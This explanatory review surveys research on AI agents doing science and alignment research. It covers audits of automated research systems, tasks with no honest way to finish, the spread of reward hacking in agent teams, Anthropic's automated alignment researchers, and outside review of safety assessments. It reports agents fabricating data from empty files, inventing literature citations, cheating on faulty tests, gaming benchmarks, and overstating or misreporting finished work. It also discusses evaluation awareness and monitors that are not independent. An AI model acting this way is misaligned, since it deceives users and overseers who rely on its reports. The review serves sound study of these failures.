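Newer systems produce papers in bulk. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human help, at about $1,040 each. These figures don't measure the quality of the papers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides better evidence about how well current models choose experiments. It set eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A "Researcher", either a person or an AI model, described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every Researcher, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results. Each Researcher had up to 40 hours of processor time.

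The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. But the problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which much research lacks.

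TasteVal also removed many opportunities for hidden errors. The Researcher could not see the final test data or write the code, and AI monitors checked the messages in both directions. Afterward, an AI auditor read the full records to look for cheating and flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. People reviewed whatever the auditor flagged, which removed false alarms but could not reveal cheating the auditor had missed. The auditor ran on Opus 5.5, so it was not an independent check on that model's work.

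### Four faults that a manuscript can hide

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) audited two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, for four faults. The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have been trained on. Each example was a row of colored shapes, and the systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a row followed a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

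**Favorable benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods. The researchers gave each system 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty, under random names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list more than 80% of the time, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty levels until it could see the best previous score on each benchmark, which revealed the easy ones. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%, according to an earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025).

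Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a system while it is developing a method, which makes the final score too high. To check for it, the researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method developed without leakage should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no clear evidence of leakage in either system. However, both systems sometimes tested their methods on only part of the data, or on new data they had made up, without saying so in the manuscript. Some of these runs scored above the limit.

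**Misused metrics.** The systems could measure success in two equally valid ways, and the researchers added errors that made one measure look worse. Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure, so the misuse looks like carelessness rather than cheating. Agent Laboratory's choice depended strongly on which measure the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist often ignored both and reported something else.

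**Selection after the fact.** Both systems produce several candidate studies and use a language model to choose which to report. That choice should not depend on the final test scores, but in both systems the model had access to them. The researchers took five candidates and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the other results unchanged. Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% of the time after it. The AI Scientist chose the worst candidate nearly half the time.

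Like the psychologists who reported only the analysis that worked, these systems can present a chance result as a finding. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors. With 10,000 test examples, the best of the five will score, on average, about half a percentage point above its true accuracy. With only 100 examples, the average excess is more than five points. So if a system quietly shrinks the test data, picking the best result afterward inflates the reported score more.

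### Why the records matter

Luo and colleagues next asked an AI auditor to judge whether projects contained these faults or undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the projects did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. Judging by the other scores they report, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from roughly a third to nearly four-fifths.

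A manuscript that reports 71% accuracy reads the same whether the agent used all the test data or a convenient subset, and whether it ran one experiment or dozens. The code shows which data the agent loaded and the logs show which results it discarded, but even a more capable reviewer cannot recover that information from the manuscript alone. AI reviewers have even given accepting scores to entirely fabricated papers.

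The auditor's task was easier than a real audit would be. It received rules describing each fault, and the researchers had planted all the examples of data leakage and misused metrics because the systems had not clearly produced any. Even with the records, the auditor seems to have flagged about one in six sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, most of its warnings would be false alarms. A journal that required full records would still need people to investigate the warnings, but they could use the records to do so.

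### Tasks with no honest way to finish

An agent may also discover that it cannot do what its user asked. Yang, Liu and Xu built 33 such situations, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. An agent might receive an empty data file, a laboratory notebook with missing steps, or instructions to use an online service without the password. Its only honest option was to explain the problem and stop.

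Seven models attempted every task, for 231 runs in total. Human judges found misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. The better-known figure of 34.2% also includes flawed work that the judges did not consider misconduct. They found misconduct in one run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 12 runs by Kimi 2.5 Pro. None of the models peeked at test data or reported only favorable metrics, which agrees with the audit of the two research systems.

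In its one case, Claude received a file of machine sensor readings that contained column headings but no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file. Kimi filled gaps in a chemistry procedure with invented details and attributed them to the literature. A chemist who followed such a procedure could have an accident.

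The instructions made honesty harder because they forbade the agent from stopping, asking for clarification or reporting failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data tasks with and without these restrictions. Agents made up data in 36 of 63 runs with the restrictions and 35 of 63 without them, but they concealed this in 13 runs with the restrictions and only two without. A user who lets an agent admit failure may therefore get invented data about as often, but the agent will usually disclose it.

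### How cheating spreads through a team

Research systems increasingly use several agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether agents also adopt one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

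When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told.

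An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated. Agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, since they often mentioned a cheat's acceptance in their reasoning. The record also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

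Vaid tried several ways to stop the spread:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, cheat not marked accepted | 64% | 21% |
| Two chat warnings, cheat not marked accepted | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

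After a chat warning, agents were much more likely to cheat if the record already marked the cheat as accepted (82%) than if it had no label (20%). Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and continued the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32% for agents who had started with an empty record.

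The results varied with the model and the problem. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, where agents saw the work of six neighbors, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on another.

Agents in a team might also check less carefully because each expects the others to do it. This diffusion of responsibility could cancel the benefit of extra checkers even if they share no blind spots. If one agent working alone catches half of all errors, but each of five agents in a team independently catches only a tenth, the team will miss 59%.

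### How close the tests come to real research

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately created conditions that encouraged misbehavior, so the rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary projects. Every problem in Vaid's main experiments had a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Yang and colleagues ordered agents to finish tasks that the agents could not complete. Still, real laboratories also lose data, set unreasonable deadlines and use faulty tests. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which some autonomous research agents reported a cheat to the others but had no way to stop it from spreading.

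Errors also turn up when no one sets traps. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a newer system of the same name, checked the scores in papers from five research systems and confirmed 22 errors. Seven came from the second version of the AI Scientist, which was also the only system that picked favorable results from different stages of a project. The paper reports no such errors in ScientistOne's own papers, but that result needs outside confirmation because the developers audited their own system.

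In one respect, the artificial tasks were easier to check than real research, because Vaid knew which test was wrong, and Yang and colleagues knew which files were empty. An open-ended project, such as research on AI alignment, may have no known answer to compare the agent's result with.

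## Automated alignment researchers: errors in individual results

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Few people work on it, and they may not keep pace if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems. One leading proposal is to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research too.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers might automate alignment research. Researchers build agents that can write code, run experiments and test other models, and confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing aims of their own. People and agents then work out how to align the next, more capable generation, and produce an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely it is to be dangerously misaligned. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys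 the new agents, which help to assess the generation after them, and people hand over more of the work each time.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that even agents with no hidden aims could produce convincing research with serious errors, which could lead people to deploy a dangerous system. They mostly set aside the danger that agents sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation of AI systems, since people would at least know that they had failed.

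### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that they have a clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, though people can still judge some of them easily. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

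Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has more of these tasks than research on making AI more capable. Developers can measure how well a model writes code, but they can't safely test whether it would misuse real power by giving it that power. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about whether the model would misuse real power.

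Even tasks that look well defined require judgment. An agent that tests another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, invent situations that might provoke them, interpret ambiguous responses, and decide what to report. A reviewer can confirm that the code ran correctly and still miss that the agent tested the wrong thing.

### Why errors could be harder to see than in human work

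Human researchers also get hard-to-supervise tasks wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in agents' work to be harder to find, partly because developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which a reviewer would notice 80. Training that penalizes whatever the reviewer notices might remove 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The work now has only 28 errors, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 29%. She finds only eight errors and may conclude that the work is nearly clean. She still misses 20, and would miss more if the training also taught the agent to make flawed work more persuasive.

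Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew about this danger might spot the file name, but models can also pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a text.

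Agents produce more work than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Later, agents may invent the measures of success that other agents optimize for, and a flaw in one of these measures would affect every study that used it. Eventually, agents may propose solutions that rest on concepts people don't have, and then even a reviewer with unlimited time couldn't check the argument.

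Most of this is reasoning about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of current models producing false proofs and overselling incomplete work, but they acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily. They do not measure how often human reviewers catch errors in AI-written alignment research. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* discusses a plan to measure this by giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them and seeing whether they found the flaws. Its author, who once proposed the plan, now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its original form, but that something similar might.

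### When trial and error is too dangerous

Other sciences have recovered from a great deal of bad judgment because later work kept testing earlier ideas. For decades in the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea.

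Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on finding mistakes later. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. Agents would therefore have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

The argument does not apply to every alignment failure. When a chatbot flatters its users, people notice, and the developer can retrain it and try again. Current models' written reasoning also often reveals their intentions. Trial and error becomes too dangerous when a system is capable enough to hide a problem and do irreversible harm. How much the argument matters therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones.

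Researchers have two main ideas for training agents to do such tasks reliably. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, but researchers can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the harder tasks. The other, scalable oversight, includes splitting a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. This helps if the smaller questions are easier, but some will still require the kind of judgment that people get wrong.

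### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that did a less fuzzy kind of alignment research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

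For each fault, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the literature. Then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and its colleagues' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, submitted it to a separate program for scoring, posted the result to a shared forum, and began again.

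The rules were meant to ensure that any improvement came from the agent's own method. An agent could not copy good behavior from itself or another leading model, use a larger model to generate training data, or train on the test questions. One AI monitor read the code to enforce these rules, and another compared the code with the agent's paper to catch misdescriptions of the experiment. The agent had to finish its paper before seeing any results, much like a psychologist who preregisters a study.

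Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior that the new model closed, so an improvement from 60% to 80% would score 50%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

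The agents made progress on all ten faults. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic. The gains also appeared on tests that the agents had not been trying to improve:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden benchmark for each fault | The top method beat the original model on all ten |
| Larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted |
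| Petri, in which an AI holds conversations designed to provoke the fault | The new model did better on almost every fault |

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had published on these faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people proposed one. However, each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Comparing averages also understates how well the best human proposals did. On deception, human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods 85%, but Claude's best method outscored the best human proposal by only 20%. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

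In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This time the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an unseen test.

### What a benchmark leaves open

In response to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues accept that automated research could be dangerous when flawed human judgment lets errors through, but say that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This answers part of the argument well. An agent can't raise a benchmark score by describing a failed method persuasively, and the hidden tests make it unlikely that the gains are just quirks of the visible benchmarks. When the researchers had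 agents work on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which shows why they needed several.

But people still choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score implies. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), shows how both can go wrong. Nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

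The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. They worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither model's judgment. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

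Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts like the one in mathematics still worked on harder problems that they had set aside for testing, because those problems had the same pattern. Only a test without that pattern, or a person who looked at how the method worked, would have exposed the shortcut. When the researchers tried one of the agents' legitimate ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, but they also warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

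The later study kept its hidden benchmarks out of the agents' reach and used monitors to look for cheating afterward. They found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the winning methods involved cheating. But the monitors and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitors were not an independent check. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning.

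The study's check for side effects gave correct numbers, but Anthropic drew too strong a conclusion from them in its summary. It wrote that the agents fixed all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". The researchers had rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. According to an appendix, however, each test was so small that a score could fall by about 11 points without triggering a rejection. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if only chance were involved, some scores should have risen. The researchers state in the appendix, but not in the summary, that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities and does not show that capabilities were unchanged.

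A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing if a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's behavioral audits of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem by rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being tested. They acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for behavior in real use, that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

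### Starting with what experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more hopeful case in April 2025, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He divides research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they mainly check whether a number improves, as Anthropic's agents did. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but they can test the predictions that follow from each interpretation. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning for a technology that doesn't exist yet, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

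Carlsmith believes that much alignment research is normal science. People have a fairly good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology, helped by experiments and by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluating research done by AIs in any field, because they want to automate medicine and engineering, and some of what they learn should carry over to alignment.

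Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual research, where experts go on disagreeing for centuries. He proposes automating experimental work first and using it to improve the tools for judging conceptual work. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, study what happens inside models, and measure when good behavior on one task carries over to another. He calls failure "unfortunately plausible" and names lack of time and investment as serious dangers.

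Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that research people can check should be easier to automate, but they disagree about how much checking can achieve. Carlsmith thinks experiments of roughly the current kind may be enough to build agents that match the best human alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the most important thing to predict is how a more capable system will behave when it could do real harm, which no safe experiment tests directly. The August study supports the first step of Carlsmith's plan, because its agents did useful experimental work. But they worked on faults for which people had already built benchmarks, so the study provides little evidence about the later steps.

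Carlsmith adds that people judge research partly by what they know about the researcher. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but they may not have the same evidence about an AI agent.

### How often models overstate their work

Ryan Greenblatt's experience suggests that such trust would have been misplaced in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, often without supervision for long periods. The models left work unfinished, reported success and played down problems. When he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its operations, it wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the model described this in its report as a deliberate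 choice to keep the old versions available.

Direct questions often exposed such problems. When Greenblatt asked a model to show him a dataset it had built, it displayed a neat sample and mentioned no faults. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately said that the dataset's questions gave away part of the answer. AI reviewers helped, but the model's write-up sometimes convinced them that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Work that involved cheating could also look better to a reviewer than honest work that had achieved more.

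This is one user's account, and Greenblatt says he gives models unusually hard tasks. He thinks the problem is worse for safety research than for ordinary programming because its results are harder to check. He predicted a 70% chance that the behavior he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. But he thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

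Developers publish some relevant measurements in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. The figures below come from Bowkis and colleagues, *Section 4a* (a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview), and Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Behavior | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (37.5% when told not to) |
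| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% (20% when told not to) |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% |
| Falsely says it finished an impossible coding task | GPT-5.5 | 29% |
| Gives a dishonest summary of code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |

The rates on impossible tasks are probably much higher than in everyday use. The drop in dishonest summaries is large, and later reports also suggest improvement. In a September card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model was less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it had completed tasks, though it sometimes overstated what a user had authorized. OpenAI reported that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. That test measured overstepping limits rather than overstating results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that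 a model that shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

The evidence from open-ended work is less encouraging. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

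Mythos 5.2 followed in November. METR (2026) found that it improved substantially on Fable 5.1 in tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with teams of scientists. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. A reviewer would need to know the field well to notice either mistake.

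## Safety assessments built from many results: correlated evidence and outside review

A developer could deploy a dangerous system even if reviewers caught every mistake in every alignment study, because someone still has to combine the studies into an overall safety assessment and could do it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues trace the danger to studies that share an assumption. If that assumption is false, the studies all mislead in the same direction, but the assessor may count them as independent evidence.

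Ten papers by AI agents might each give some evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. All ten might interpret the model's behavior through the same theory, such as the persona selection model, in which training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, the case for safety would be much weaker than it looked, even if a reviewer checked every paper and found no miscalculation.

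### Ten studies and one assumption

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Before any study, there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous aim. Researchers run ten studies, each of which comes out favorable 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. All ten come out favorable.

The probability that the model is dangerous starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A dangerous model is half as likely as a safe one to produce a favorable result, so each favorable result halves the odds. If the studies are independent, ten favorable results divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. That leaves odds of 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.024%.

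Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and each comes out favorable 80% of the time regardless. A safe model still passes all ten with a probability of 0.8^10, or 10.7%. For a dangerous model, the probability is

0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0107 = 0.0108

or about 1.1%. A dangerous model is therefore about a tenth as likely as a safe one to pass everything, when it seemed to be a thousandth as likely. The odds fall only to about 1 to 40, which is a probability of 2.5%, a hundred times the first answer.

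| Favorable studies | Risk left if independent | Risk left with a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Adding studies that depend on the same assumption soon stops helping, as does adding checkers who share a blind spot. An eleventh favorable study of this kind would lower the risk only from 2.46% to 2.45%, while one that did not depend on the assumption would halve it. Testing the assumption directly could lower the risk further, to 0.27% if the evidence cut the assumption's chance of being false from 10% to 1%. The ten studies can't supply that evidence, because a safe model produces the same results whether the assumption is true or not.

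A real assumption might be only partly wrong, which would put the answer between the two columns. Even a safe model would pass all ten studies only about 11% of the time, so a reader should also ask whether somebody left failures out of the perfect record, as psychologists often did.

### Where the correlation comes from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation. The first is the agents. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set during training) and learned from the same data. Copies trained against the same reward model, a program that scores their output, also inherit its biases. The second is the human reviewers, who share biases. The third is the research process, since people and agents in one field use the same methods and concepts.

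Human research already has the last two problems. Automation adds the first and also produces more papers, so there are more possible connections to find. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to read a model's internal activity. Others don't show up when someone compares papers two at a time, because three or more papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. For example, if you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, you have three facts. Knowing one of them doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two lets you work out the third.

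The connections between results can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, which is reasonable for a weak model. If the next model learns to do it, that assumption fails in all of those papers at once.

A similar problem may already affect real safety evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The disclosure doesn't prove that any model learned this, but if one did, three kinds of evidence that look separate would all be weaker. Monitors that read the reasoning would miss more, and so would researchers who search it for plans to cheat or for signs that the model has recognized a test.

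### What a map of the evidence can and cannot do

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the Bayesian belief network from safety engineers, who also have to combine related pieces of evidence. This is a diagram in which each claim is a point, arrows show which claims depend on which, and each claim has a probability for every state of the claims it depends on. In the example above, the assumption would be one extra point with arrows to all ten studies. A computer could then calculate the 2.5%.

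Drawing the diagram makes people write down their assumptions and helps them see which one is most worth testing, but it can't reveal an assumption that nobody thought of. The assessor also has to guess the 10%. If the guess were 30%, the remaining risk would be 7%. In this example the remaining risk is roughly a quarter of the assessor's guess, so even with data from ten studies, the conclusion depends mostly on one person's judgment about one theory.

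People would probably need agents to draw the map for a large body of AI-written research, and those agents might leave out exactly the assumptions they share. An agent could simplify the map by picking out a few crucial papers, but the assessment would then depend on which papers it picked.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a variant in which one agent designs a few new studies to capture what the whole body of research found. Another agent tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success measures how much of the original findings those studies preserve. People would have far less to check. However, the score rises when the new studies agree with the original research, so a false assumption behind all of that research could carry over into them.

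### Anthropic's risk report

The best public example of an overall safety assessment, and of outsiders checking one, comes from Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The case for this rating has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behavior, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

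The claim about unnoticed misalignment is a small exercise in adding up evidence. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, and rates the conclusion of each one only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely":

- experience with its earlier models (unlikely)
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial (somewhat unlikely)
- the particular way it trained these models (somewhat unlikely)
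- the results of its alignment assessment (unlikely)

Four modest arguments can make a strong one if they are independent, but these probably aren't entirely independent. Anthropic's evidence that its earlier models behaved well comes partly from similar tests. If models often recognize tests and behave better during them, the first and last arguments are both weaker. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of its own safety.

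### What METR agreed with, and why

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

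This agreement is more worrying than it sounds. If the models were safe because alignment training worked, there would be some reason to expect the next model to be safe too. Their limited ability is no reason to expect this, and Anthropic has released more capable models since the report's July cutoff. On METR's reading, much of the evidence in the eight claims added little, and the conclusion depended largely on the models' limited ability, which Anthropic is working to increase.

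METR had read an internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read the published report carefully would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

The same thing happened with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Neither statement in the public report was false,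 but leaving out the uncertainty made the result look more settled than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests of the model.

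### More access, less to publish

METR's October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticize its reasoning but had no new data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After receiving Anthropic's comments, the reviewers made only minor changes that did not alter any conclusions.

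Anthropic has since let METR see much more, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, and it provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

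The first large test of such access was METR's eleven-week study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's work, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the main benchmark index.

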